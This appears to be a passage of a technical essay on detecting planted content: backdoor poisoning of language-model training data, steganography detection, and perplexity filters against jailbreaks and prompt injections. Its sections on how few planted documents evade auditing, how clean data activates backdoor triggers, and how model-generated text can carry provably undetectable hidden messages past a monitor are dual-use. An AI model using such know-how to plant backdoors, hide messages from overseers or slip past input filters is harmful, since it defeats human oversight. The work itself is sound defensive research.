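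Some of this material has already reached public datasets. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from three sites running such tools in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. One page from a crawler trap was in FineWeb, a filtered corpus that developers use for pretraining. These numbers are small, and nobody has shown that the documents changed a model's behaviour.

A more thorough way to process documents is to have a language model rewrite them before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the planted signal from attacks that relied on unnatural strings, but preserved about two thirds of planted claims written in natural language. Unnatural planted text was also much easier to deal with when filtering fine-tuning data.

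### How many documents an auditor has to read

If automatic filters can't be trusted, an auditor can read a random sample. How many documents this takes depends on the poison rate ε. Each random draw misses the planted documents with probability 1 − ε, so the chance that n draws all miss is (1 − ε)^n. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one planted document, this has to fall to 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε.

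Seeing one planted document may not be enough, because a single strange page on the web is not suspicious. An auditor might notice a pattern only after seeing the same strange feature twice. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least two planted documents, the auditor needs to sample about 4.7/ε documents.

| Poison rate | Sample needed to draw one | Sample needed to draw two | Time to read the smaller sample at one minute per document |
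|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 50 hours |
| 0.0005% | 600,000 | 950,000 | 10,000 hours |
| 0.00016% | 1.9 million | 3.0 million | 31,000 hours |

All three rates come from experiments in which planting worked to some degree. At 0.1%, the largest agent that Hu and colleagues trained, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts that contained the file-path trigger. A single attempt succeeded 50.9% of the time. Over 32 attempts, the success rate was 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. With the unnatural string as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%.

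The run at a 0.0005% poison rate had a 1.4% success rate, but it used that weaker trigger, so the lower poison rate alone doesn't explain the drop from 92.7%. The gibberish backdoor in the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained has the lowest poison rate in the table.

Both teams measured ε as a share of tokens, but an auditor draws documents. The planted documents averaged about 200 tokens in the 0.0005% run and 1,680 in the work by Souly and colleagues. If an ordinary document had 600 tokens, the auditor would need about 200,000 draws in the first case and more than 5 million in the second.

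The size of the corpus matters only through ε, the fraction of its documents that are planted. But if 250 planted documents are always enough for an attack, ε falls as the corpus grows, and the auditor has to read 3/250 of the corpus, or 1.2%, however large it is. In a corpus of 260 million documents, that means reading about 3 million.

The same formula shows that a clean sample proves little. An auditor who reads 10,000 random documents and finds no planted ones can be 95% confident that ε is below 0.03%, assuming perfect recognition of planted documents. A corpus of 100 million documents could still contain nearly 30,000 planted ones, about 120 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed.

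An auditor is unlikely to recognise every planted document. If the auditor recognises only a share r of those in the sample, the sample has to grow to 3/(rε) documents, where ε is the poison rate. At a poison rate of 0.1%, recognising only 5% of planted documents raises the required sample from 3,000 documents to 60,000. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted ended in long runs of random tokens, which a reader would at least notice, but the more effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiments were written as ordinary technical prose.

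A planted document is harder to recognize in a diverse corpus, because an odd document attracts less attention when many others are odd too. The corpus's diversity does not change the chance of drawing a planted document.

A filter can reduce the number of documents an auditor must read if it flags planted documents more often than ordinary ones. Suppose the poison rate is 0.0005% and a filter has a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1%. Planted documents are then about 20 times as common among the flagged documents as in the whole corpus, so an auditor who reads only flagged documents needs to read 30,000 instead of 600,000. The filter is still far too weak to clean the data, since it misses 80% of the planted documents. A filter whose two rates are equal, as they nearly were for the biased short answers, doesn't reduce the amount of reading.

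### When clean data activates planted data

Clean data can hide planted examples, and it can also determine what they do to a model. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 planted examples in which a user named Michael asks for numbers and receives a list of them. Another copy of the model had written the lists under an instruction to answer only in German, but the lists contained no German. The fine-tuned model never replied in German to ordinary questions.

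Clarke and colleagues then kept the same planted examples and added 100,000 clean ones, in which the model had written lists for other users without the German instruction. A model fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

Longer training doesn't explain the change. When Clarke and colleagues trained on the planted examples alone for as many steps as the mixture required, the model still gave no German answers. With 20 times as many planted examples and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time. In datasets with a fixed total of 30,000 examples, German answers were most common, at 58.7%, when 30% of the examples were planted, and absent when all or none were.

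The effect also appears outside lists of numbers. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Clarke and colleagues planted digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7 in the training data. The patch caused the classifier to label 9.8% of other digits as 7 at first, and 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. Another experiment used examples of a model gaming its tests under a prompt that asked it to do so. The share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when the dataset also included clean examples.

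### Why more clean data can help the attacker

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every planted example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the planted examples alone can't show which is associated with the hidden behaviour. Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which rules out the task and leaves the trigger.

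To put this in numbers, let t be the part of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task, and g the part that it attributes to the trigger. Training then amounts to choosing t and g to minimise

n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + q × n_c)t² + c × g².

Here n_p is the number of planted examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The first term makes t and g add up to nearly 1, because planted examples are paired with the full behaviour. The second term pushes t towards 0 and grows with the number of clean examples. The factor q, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the planted one. The constants a and c represent the model's tendency to stay as it was before fine-tuning. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task makes up most of each example and the trigger is only a name, so the model can link the behaviour to the task more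 easily than to the trigger.

The solution for g is

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so g is the share of the behaviour that appears in the answer. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 planted examples alone give g = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises g to 0.76, but adding any number of unrelated examples (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

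The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Replacing the clean lists of numbers with general instructions and answers reduced the share of German answers to zero. Removing the names from all the examples had the same effect, since the model then had no trigger to learn. The model also needed a minimum number of planted examples to learn the behaviour, as the term c/n_p implies. With 100,000 clean examples, about 500 planted ones were enough.

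The formula fails in at least one case. It predicts that planted examples alone can never have much effect, however many there are, but 50,000 of them were enough to teach the behaviour to a second, smaller model. Clarke and colleagues present the regression as a simplified hypothesis. Their language experiments cover only two fairly small models, fine-tuned on data made for the purpose, and don't test pretraining.

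Other experiments found different effects of clean data. In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues saw little change when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and in the experiments by Draganov and colleagues, clean data could weaken the bias. These results don't necessarily conflict. In the regression model, clean data strengthens a backdoor only if the planted examples don't already show that the behavior depends on the trigger. Souly and colleagues always included harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, so their training data already showed this. The bias that Draganov and colleagues measured had no trigger, so clean data couldn't strengthen it in this way.

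### Auditing datasets separately

One way to audit a dataset is to fine-tune a small model on it and look for bad behaviour. But developers often combine datasets from several suppliers. If one supplied the 5,000 planted examples and another the 100,000 clean ones, each dataset would pass this test, but training on both together would create a backdoor. An auditor who tests data by its effects therefore has to test the mixture the developer will use, and retest it whenever it changes. Even then, the test has to include prompts with the trigger, which the auditor may not know.

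Filters that examine the text have a related problem. Every example in the planted dataset mentions Michael, so the name isn't unusual when that dataset is examined alone. It marks out a small group only in the mixture, where it appears in about 5% of the examples. An auditor might therefore be able to use the same contrast that teaches the model to respond to the trigger, by comparing the lists written for Michael with those written for everyone else. It is unknown whether this would work, and the auditor would first have to pick out the name from all the other features that divide the data into groups.

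Clarke and colleagues suggest another precaution, which doesn't require finding the planted examples. Before combining datasets, a developer could remove or standardise features that identify the source, such as templates or tags. This would take away some possible triggers, but a name or any other ordinary part of a prompt could still act as one.

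## Detecting hidden messages in images and text

An auditor of training text rarely knows beforehand what the planted documents will look like. Researchers who study steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking object, usually assume that the analyst already knows the hiding method and lacks only the secret key shared by the sender and receiver. The analyst then mainly has to learn the background, so the field has some of the clearest measurements of how much worse a detector performs when the background is unfamiliar.

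Researchers call an ordinary image or text a cover, and one with a hidden message a stego object. Adding the message is called embedding. The analyst only has to tell stego objects from covers, not read the message. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, consider a hiding method broken once someone can detect its use.

### Measuring how well a message is hidden

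Let P_c be the distribution of covers and P_s the distribution of stego objects. The usual measure of security, proposed by the cryptographer Christian Cachin, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

D = Σ P_c(x) log(P_c(x) / P_s(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible object x and log is the natural logarithm. D is zero when the distributions are identical. Like total variation distance, it caps what any detector can achieve. It is easier to use when a sender transmits many objects, because the divergences of independent objects add up. Ten images have ten times the D of one.

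The cap follows from the data-processing inequality. A detector reduces each object to a yes or a no, and this can't increase the divergence. If α is the false positive rate and β is the share of stego objects missed, then

α log(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log((1 − α) / β) ≤ D.

When α is zero, this becomes β ≥ e^(−D). If D = 0.02, a detector that never raises a false alarm must miss at least 98% of stego objects, and one that flags 5% of covers can flag at most 10.6% of stego objects.

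A method is perfectly secure if D is exactly zero. Cachin also gave a looser definition, which requires only that D divided by the length of the cover shrink to zero. Wang and Moulin warn against this definition in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*. If D grows as the square root of the length, for example, the method meets the looser definition, but D still grows without limit and the analyst's error rate can fall to zero.

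D is zero only if the sender produces each object exactly as often as it occurs among covers. A sender who knew P_c could do this by generating covers from it, using the message to select each one. Wang and Moulin prove that when a cover consists of independent symbols from a known distribution, the length of a perfectly hidden message can grow in proportion to the cover's length. But nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, so the sender has to use an approximate model. Wherever the model is wrong, P_s differs from P_c, and the analyst has a difference to detect.

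Barni and colleagues conclude that perfect security requires knowledge of the cover distribution. The one exception is to leave every photograph unaltered and choose which one to send, so that the choice carries the message. This works for any distribution, but it is of little practical use because sending b bits means looking through about 2^b photographs. Twenty bits, less than three letters of ordinary text, would take about a million photographs.

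### The square root law

Real methods leave D above zero, so the sender has to decide how large a message is safe. Suppose a cover has n elements, such as pixels, that vary independently with distribution p. Embedding changes m of them, chosen at random, and a changed element has distribution q. To the analyst, each element then comes from the mixture

(1 − r)p + rq, where r = m/n.

This is the same mixture as in a poisoned dataset, with r in place of the poison rate. The divergence for one element is the average, over p, of −log(1 + r(q/p − 1)). When r is small, the logarithm can be expanded in powers of r. The first-order term averages to zero because p and q both add up to 1, which leaves r²χ²/2, where χ² is the chi-square divergence of q from p. Adding up the n elements gives

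D ≈ n × r²χ²/2 = m²χ²/(2n).

Under the square root law of steganography, the number of changes made to a cover (the image or text that hides the message) can grow only as the square root of the cover's size if the risk of detection is to stay constant. If each change carries a fixed amount of the message, a cover four times as large can hold a message only twice as long at the same risk.

The table assumes that χ² = 1 and that the analyst uses the best possible detector at a 5% false positive rate. If the sender follows the law, the detector always catches about 7% of stego objects. The last two columns are for a sender who instead changes 0.02% of every cover.

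| Elements in the cover | Changes under the square root law | Changes at a constant 0.02% | Stego objects caught at a constant 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200 | 200 | 7% |
| 4 million | 400 | 800 | 11% |
| 100 million | 2,000 | 20,000 | 64% |

The derivation assumes independent elements, which pixels are not, but the law also has other support. *Locally Square Distortion and Batch Steganographic Capacity* starts from theoretical results suggesting that detectability within one object grows with the square of the number of changes, as m² does here, and derives the consequences of spreading a message over several covers. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* explains how the law applies to a single cover and describes experiments with three real hiding methods. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) calls the law both a collection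 of theorems and an empirical observation.

The square root law applies only to imperfect methods. As Ker (2017) notes in *The square root law of steganography*, the capacity of a perfect method grows linearly with the size of the cover. This is consistent with the formula, because a perfect method has χ² = 0, so D stays at zero however many changes the sender makes.

The law also covers a sender who transmits many images over time. According to Barni and colleagues, the total message can grow no faster than the square root of the number of images, or the analyst will eventually detect it with near certainty. A sender who hides the same amount in every image will therefore be caught. Someone poisoning training data can be in a better position, because if 250 documents are enough for any corpus, m stays fixed while n grows, and D falls.

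### Why texture hides what smooth areas reveal

The quantity χ² depends on how noisy the cover is. Suppose embedding raises or lowers a pixel by one grey level with equal probability, and that the pixel's natural noise is normal with a standard deviation of σ grey levels. Ignoring the rounding of pixel values,

χ² = cosh(1/σ²) − 1,

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. For σ = 1 this is 0.54, and for σ = 10 it is 0.00005. With D held at 0.02, an image of a million pixels can absorb about 270 changes in the first case and 28,000 in the second. Ten times the noise gives about a hundred times the room.

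The same change is easier to detect in some parts of a photograph than in others. According to Barni and colleagues, changes show in blue sky, water, overexposed pixels and out-of-focus areas, and are harder to see in sand, grass and trees. Modern hiding methods account for this difference in selecting which pixels to alter.

The σ in the formula is the variation that remains after the analyst has predicted a pixel as well as possible from its neighbours. This unpredictable variation helps the sender hide a message, but an image can look varied and have very little of it. A photograph of a sunset may contain every shade from black to bright orange, but each pixel is very close in shade to the ones beside it, so a small change stands out. Detectors therefore usually begin by filtering out most of the picture and keeping the fine noise.

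In *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2022) processed the same photographs from one camera model with different settings, then hid messages in the results at a fixed rate per pixel. Half the images in each test set contained messages, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. A detector trained and tested on one version of the photographs with no denoising misclassified 5% of images. When the only change was heavy denoising, the detector trained on that version misclassified 0.18%, because there was much less camera noise to conceal the messages.

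### How much a language model's text can carry

The exact cover distribution is unknown for photographs, but a sender who hides a message in a language model's text has access to it, because the model computes a probability for each possible next token. If the sender uses the message to choose tokens without changing these probabilities, the text has the same distribution as the model's normal output.

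The limit is then the entropy of each choice,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the probability of the i-th possible token. Entropy measures, in bits, how much a reader learns on average from seeing which token came out. The message can't contribute more than that. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and a single alternative has 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits, and the choice carries almost nothing. A model asked to recite the alphabet leaves practically no room for a message.

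Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, measured the entropy of three models of roughly 7 billion parameters as they answered ordinary prompts. The last column gives the longest message that an 800-token answer could carry at that entropy, at 8 bits per character.

| Model | Entropy per token | Limit for 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.62 bits | 62 characters |
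| Mistral | 0.82 bits | 82 characters |
| Qwen2 | 1.56 bits | 156 characters |

A sender can exceed the limit only by distorting the probabilities, which gives the analyst something to detect. For messages within the limit, Pang and Bai trained a text classifier on normal and message-carrying output for each of eight hiding methods, and its scores stayed between 50% and 55%, close to guessing. The classifier saw only 2,000 texts per test, so this result alone is weak evidence that the messages are undetectable. A mathematical proof provides stronger evidence by showing that no efficient detector can do noticeably better than guessing, provided that the method's random numbers are sound.

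The proof compares the text with what the same model would otherwise have written. It doesn't protect the sender if the model's normal output would look out of place, for example on an account where the monitor expects a person to be writing. As in images, how much can be hidden depends on how unpredictable the background is. But with text from a model, the sender can match the background exactly, so the analyst gains nothing by learning it better.

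### When the detector has learned the wrong background

With photographs, both sides have to estimate the background. An analyst typically collects images, embeds messages in copies of them and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The analyst then applies the classifier to images from another cover source, meaning a different camera, settings or processing. Researchers call this difference cover-source mismatch.

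Mismatch is a serious problem because hidden messages are so faint. In *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis*, a systematic review of 102 papers, Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne (2024) point out that embedding a message often changes an image's features much less than those features differ between two sources. In most other uses of machine learning, the pattern of interest is strong enough to detect even when the camera changes.

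Suppose that in source A a feature averages 0 for covers and 1 for stego images, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for each. A cutoff of 0.5 misclassifies 0.6% of images. In source B, sharpening has raised every value by 3, so covers average 3 and stego images 4, and the same cutoff flags nearly every image. In source C, denoising has lowered every value by 3, and the cutoff flags almost none. The error rate is about 50% in both B and C if half the images are stego, although a cutoff of 3.5 in B or −2.5 in C would bring it back to 0.6%.

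Two definitions separate the difficulty of the background from the cost of not knowing it. Write E(S, T) for the error rate of a detector trained on source S and tested on source T. The intrinsic difficulty of T is the error that remains when the training source is right:

intrinsic difficulty of T = E(T, T).

The regret is the extra error from training on S instead:

regret = E(S, T) − E(T, T).

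In the example, all three sources have an intrinsic difficulty of 0.6%, and using A's detector on B or C gives a regret of 49.4 percentage points. Intrinsic difficulty reflects how much covers and stego images overlap for that kind of detector. Regret does not depend on this overlap, and better training data can remove it.

Regret depends on the direction of the mismatch. Mallet and colleagues illustrate this with two sources, X and Y, whose intrinsic difficulties are 20% and 35%. A detector trained on Y has an error of 33% on X, a regret of 13 points. A detector trained on X has an error of 38% on Y, a regret of 3 points. The second error is higher, but 35 points of it are Y's intrinsic difficulty. A symmetric measure of the distance between two sources can't capture this difference in regret.

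The two versions of the photographs that differed only in denoising show how large regret can get.

| Training images | Error on images without denoising | Error on heavily denoised images |
|---|---|---|
| Without denoising | 5% | 77% |
| Heavily denoised | 48% | 0.18% |

An error of 77% is far worse than guessing. The false positive rate exceeded the true positive rate by 54 points, so the detector flagged ordinary images much more often than stego ones. The heavily denoised source was the easiest possible background for a detector trained on it, but the worst for one trained on a different source. The subjects, the camera and the hiding method were the same throughout.

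More powerful detectors have not solved the problem. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors, seven of them neural networks, on two image collections. For one method that hides a whole picture inside another, four of the networks had F1 scores between 0.97 and 0.99 on the collection they were trained on. (F1 combines the share of stego images caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) On the other collection, they scored between 0.01 and 0.03, which means they caught no more than about 3% of the stego images. As in source C, the detectors failed by missing messages rather than by raising false alarms.

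A mismatch between sources harms detection most when embedding makes a change that is small compared with the difference between the sources. Two of the seven picture-hiding methods left such consistent traces that most of the networks still detected them almost perfectly when the collection changed.

### Contests and causes

Image analysts learned about mismatch partly through public contests. In 2010 the organisers of BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System) processed all the training images with one script but added some JPEGs straight from a camera to the test set. According to Mallet and colleagues, every competitor did markedly worse on those images.

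Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas (2019) wanted the contest described in *The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge* to reproduce the conditions a forensic analyst faces, so they made many kinds of image source central to the task and included several hiding methods suited to colour JPEGs. They also designed the ranking with false positives in mind. A second contest followed in 2020. Researchers still use the ALASKA collection, which has about 80,000 images from 479 cameras, with light-sensitivity settings from ISO 16 to ISO 51,200.

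Mallet and colleagues gathered results from earlier experiments to find out which differences between sources matter most. They sorted the causes into six groups: picture content, device, colour processing, filtering, resizing and JPEG compression. JPEG compression had the largest effect. Later processing steps generally mattered more than earlier ones, probably because each step overwrites part of the noise pattern left by the steps before it.

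The ranking is approximate. To compare experiments with different baselines, the review divides regret by intrinsic difficulty, so a rise in error from 1% to 3% counts the same as a rise from 15% to 45%. Colour processing ranks high partly because one experiment had very low baseline errors. In other experiments, the choice of method for reconstructing colours from the camera's sensor mattered less than filtering or resizing. The review could not produce a similar ranking for audio, video or text because there was too little research.

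In 2022 Abecidan and colleagues kept JPEG compression fixed and tested all 243 combinations of settings for five other processing steps. Denoising, sharpening and reducing the image size did the most to make a source unusual, and none of them changes what the picture shows. For a steganography detector, pictures of cats, mountains and streets can therefore form a homogeneous background if they all came from one camera and one program, and two photographs of the same cat can belong to very different backgrounds.

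### Three photographers on Flickr

Most of these experiments used processing that the researchers had chosen themselves. In *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026) used photographs whose processing they didn't know. They searched Flickr, a photo-sharing website, for people who had each posted thousands of pictures from one camera model with the same compression settings. They found three people, one with a Sony, one with a Nikon and one with a Canon.

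The researchers converted the pictures to greyscale and hid messages in some of them. For each photographer, they trained one detector on 1,000 pairs of that person's images, with and without messages, to measure the intrinsic difficulty. They then trained others on images from elsewhere. In the naive approach, they compressed raw ALASKA images with the photographer's settings and ignored all other processing.

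Two approaches used a pool of eight representative sources. One mixed all eight into a single training set. The other chose the closest source, either once for the photographer, using a distance between image features, or separately for each image, using a classifier.

The last approach, data adaptation, started with 500 of the photographer's images, with no labels showing which contained messages. It learned a small filter that gave the raw ALASKA images similar fine noise, then trained a detector on the filtered images. The first row of the table gives error rates, and the other rows give regret in percentage points.

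| Training images | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photographer's own (error rate) | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Naive | 37 | 30 | 45 |
| Mixture of eight sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| Closest source for the photographer | 27 | 17 | 48 |
| Closest source for each image | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| Data adaptation | 7–9 | 6–9 | 24–27 |

The detectors were almost always correct with the right training images, but with naive ones the total error was 38% for the Sony, 33% for the Nikon and 46% for the Canon, which is close to guessing. They failed because they had learned a different background from that of the test images. Overlap between covers and stego images can't explain the errors, because the first row shows that the two were easy to separate. A wide mixture of sources can't explain them either, because each test involved one photographer, one camera model and one compression setting.

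Adaptation recovered 28 to 30 of the 37 points for the Sony, 21 to 24 of the 30 for the Nikon and 18 to 21 of the 45 for the Canon. Each range covers three cases, with messages in none, half or all of the 500 images. The similar results suggest that an analyst doesn't need a sample known to be clean. Embedding barely changes how the noise in neighbouring pixels is related, and the method used only the parts of each image least likely to contain a message. Without that restriction, the method did not work reliably when some or all of the images contained messages.

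The filter was probably too simple for the Canon. In a preliminary test with artificial processing that such a filter can reproduce, adaptation cut the regret from 50 points to 2 for denoising and from 27 to 0 for sharpening. But a single filter can't reproduce resizing or strongly non-linear edits, and people who edit their photographs may well use both. The method also assumes that all the suspect images went through the same processing.

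The intrinsic difficulties are very low partly because the messages were large. When Abecidan and colleagues tried a more usual message size in the 2022 experiments, many of the sources had an intrinsic difficulty of about 50%. On those sources, the detector learned nothing even from the right images, so there was no regret to measure. The Flickr figures also don't show how large regret is for the average photographer, because they cover only three photographers, one hiding method and one simple type of detector.

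### Many sources or the closest one

An analyst who can't obtain images from the right source has two standard options. The holistic approach is to train a single detector on a mixture of many sources. The atomistic approach is to keep a separate detector for each source and use the one whose source is closest to the suspect images.

Choosing the closest source works best when the pool contains a good match. If the pool contains the right source and the analyst identifies it, the regret is zero. A detector trained on a mixture, by contrast, usually does slightly worse on each source than one trained only on that source. In the Nikon result, for example, the regret was 0 when a classifier chose a source for each image and 7 when the detector was trained on the mixture.

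The analyst needs some way to measure closeness without knowing which suspect images contain messages. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis*, compared several on 1,000 artificial sources. The most successful looks at the directions in which each source's features vary. If θ_1 to θ_k are the angles between the main directions of the two sources, the distance is

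(sin²θ_1 + … + sin²θ_k) / k.

It is 0 when the directions coincide and 1 when they are all perpendicular. The table shows how often each way of choosing led to a regret of more than 5 points. The ranges again reflect different shares of stego images among the suspect images.

| Way of choosing the training source | Sources with regret above 5 points |
|---|---|
| Closest average features | 14–20% |
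| Closest overall distribution | 8–10% |
| Classifier that chooses for each image | 9% |
| Closest directions of variation | 1.5–2% |

These figures used 500 suspect images per source. With 100, the best method exceeded 5 points for 3% to 5% of sources, but with 10 it did so for 24% to 45%. An analyst with only a few suspect images can't estimate their directions of variation well enough to choose.

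On Flickr, the same distance gave the worst results of any method that tried to account for the photographers' processing. For the Canon, it did worse than the naive approach, with a regret of 48 points against 45. In the 2023 test, the suspect images and the candidates came from the same grid of processing settings, so a fairly close match usually existed. On Flickr, the analyst had eight candidates, and the photographers' editing might resemble none of them, so even the candidate ranked closest could be a poor match.

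Errors in choosing the closest source also add to the detector's own errors. A batch of images from mixed origins has no single closest source, although a classifier that treats each image separately can handle this.

Training on many sources avoids the choice, and Mallet and colleagues found that it had the lowest regret overall in the experiments they compared. It fails when the suspect source is unlike everything in the mixture, and it can also fail on a source that is in the mixture. Suppose covers from source D average 1 on the feature in the earlier example, as stego images from source A do. A detector trained on both sources can't classify a value of 1 correctly for both unless another feature identifies the source. Adding training sources therefore makes an unfamiliar background less likely but can create overlap between covers and stego images that neither source had on its own.

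More variety doesn't always help, either. In 2022 Abecidan and colleagues selected a subset of their 243 sources so that each of the 243 had low regret with at least one source in the subset. Five sources were enough to keep every regret within 10 points, but 26 were needed to keep it within 2. They then dropped every selected source that had low regret on fewer than ten of the 243, trained neural networks on mixtures of the rest, and compared them with networks trained on larger collections. The table shows three of these mixtures and their regret on images from Flickr and from two older research collections, BOSS and BOWS-2.

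| Training set | Number of images | Regret on Flickr | Regret on BOSS and BOWS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALASKA | 64,000 | 19 | 5 |
| All 243 sources | 64,000 | 18 | 6 |
| Selected for regret within 2 points | 18,000 | 18 | 8 |
| Selected for regret within 8 points | 11,000 | 10 | 13 |
| Selected for regret within 10 points | 7,000 | 13 | 10 |

The mixture of 11,000 images had about half the regret of ALASKA on Flickr with roughly a sixth of the data. Random selections of the same number of sources averaged a regret of 17, so using fewer sources doesn't explain the improvement. But ALASKA did much better on the older collections, and no training set was best on both those and Flickr. The mixture was also the best of five on Flickr, and the regrets of the five followed no clear order, so some of its success may be luck.

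The sender can make either approach harder by choosing covers from a source that the analyst is unlikely to have prepared for. Mallet and colleagues compare this to a modified game of rock-paper-scissors, in which the analyst wins if their choices match and the sender wins if they differ. The sender doesn't know which detector the analyst will use, so an unusual source is still risky. If its images are heavily denoised, for example, an analyst who has prepared for it would find almost every message.

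## Monitoring model inputs and outputs

An operator who monitors a language model has a much less predictable background than an image analyst, who knows that every suspect item is a photograph. Users may send questions, poems, error logs or spreadsheets in any language, and the mixture changes over time. The planted content is usually a crafted prompt, such as a jailbreak or a prompt injection. A jailbreak gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page.

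### Flagging improbable prompts

A perplexity filter uses a language model as its estimate of the background distribution. The model reads the prompt and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of t tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))).

A token's surprisal is −log p, which is high when the token is improbable. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

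Suppose ordinary tokens have an average surprisal of 3, which gives a perplexity of 20, and tokens in a string of gibberish average 9. A 30-token request followed by 20 tokens of gibberish then averages 5.4, which gives a perplexity of 221, so a threshold of 100 would catch it.

Researchers tried such filters in 2023, after others had published software that automatically searched for jailbreaks and produced strings of this kind. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to score 1,407 machine-generated prompts. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and every prompt that counted as a real attack was above 200.

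But some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. High scores came from code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, languages other than English, and prompts of only a word or two. Short prompts score erratically partly because perplexity depends on the average surprisal per token, which is noisier over fewer tokens. If the surprisal of single tokens has a standard deviation of 3, the average over 100 independent tokens has a typical error of 0.3, which changes the perplexity by a factor of about 1.35. Over four tokens, the typical error is 1.5, which changes it by a factor of about 4.5.

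Alon and Kamfonas therefore added length as a second feature. The machine-generated attacks were long, while many of the ordinary prompts with huge perplexities were very short. A classifier using both features caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people, which read like ordinary prose.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity in a list of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter caught at least 99% of machine-generated attacks with each of five models, but it also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions (2.7% to 11.1%, depending on the model). The list was probably too narrow a background to represent what people normally ask.

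Long documents cause a different problem. The 20 tokens of gibberish that raised a short prompt's perplexity to 221 would raise that of a 2,000-token document only from 20 to 21. Jain and colleagues also tested a windowed filter, which splits the text into chunks of ten tokens and flags it if any chunk scores too high. (*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* goes further and judges each token in its context.)

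Checking text in windows finds a short string anywhere in the text, but a long document contains many windows, and each one can raise a false alarm. If each ordinary window had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the filter would flag 0.5% of 50-token prompts and 18% of 2,000-token documents. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, which used fairly short instructions, using windows raised the average false positive rate from 6.3% to 8.9%.

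### Fluent attacks

Gibberish is now easier to detect than fluent adversarial text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses perplexity filters for emails that a model retrieves, and predicts that they will work only against attacks that people can't read. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a test of a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attempts succeeded.

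*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured the perplexity of fluent documents planted in three collections that a model searches before it answers. In a collection covering general knowledge, clean documents had a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1. The planted ones clustered around 12.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Using perplexity to detect the planted documents gave an AUROC of 0.548, barely better than guessing.

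The paper attributes the filter's failure to the wide variation among clean documents. But AUROC depends only on how documents rank, so a few clean documents with enormous perplexities can't explain the result. A value near 0.5 means that the planted documents rank near the middle of the clean ones, so roughly half the clean documents must also score below about 12. The filter fails because of this overlap, and it would fail just as badly without the most extreme clean documents.

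The same attack method gave an AUROC of 0.760 in a collection for questions that need several documents to answer, and 0.197 in a finance collection. In the finance collection, planted documents were usually more predictable than clean ones, as were the planted tweets in the training-data experiments. The planted documents differed between the two collections, so the background may not account for the whole gap in AUROC.

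### Harmless text in unusual forms

*Lessons from Defending Gemini* warns that a single threshold may not suit every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. A filter may also estimate the background poorly in languages that were rare in its model's training data. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognise machine-written text, compared two models for computing it. GPT-2, which was trained on less data, most of it English, gave weaker and less stable estimates in other languages. Switching to it raised the overall false positive rate by about 6 percentage points. Better training data can reduce such errors, as it can when a steganography detector has learned the wrong cover source.

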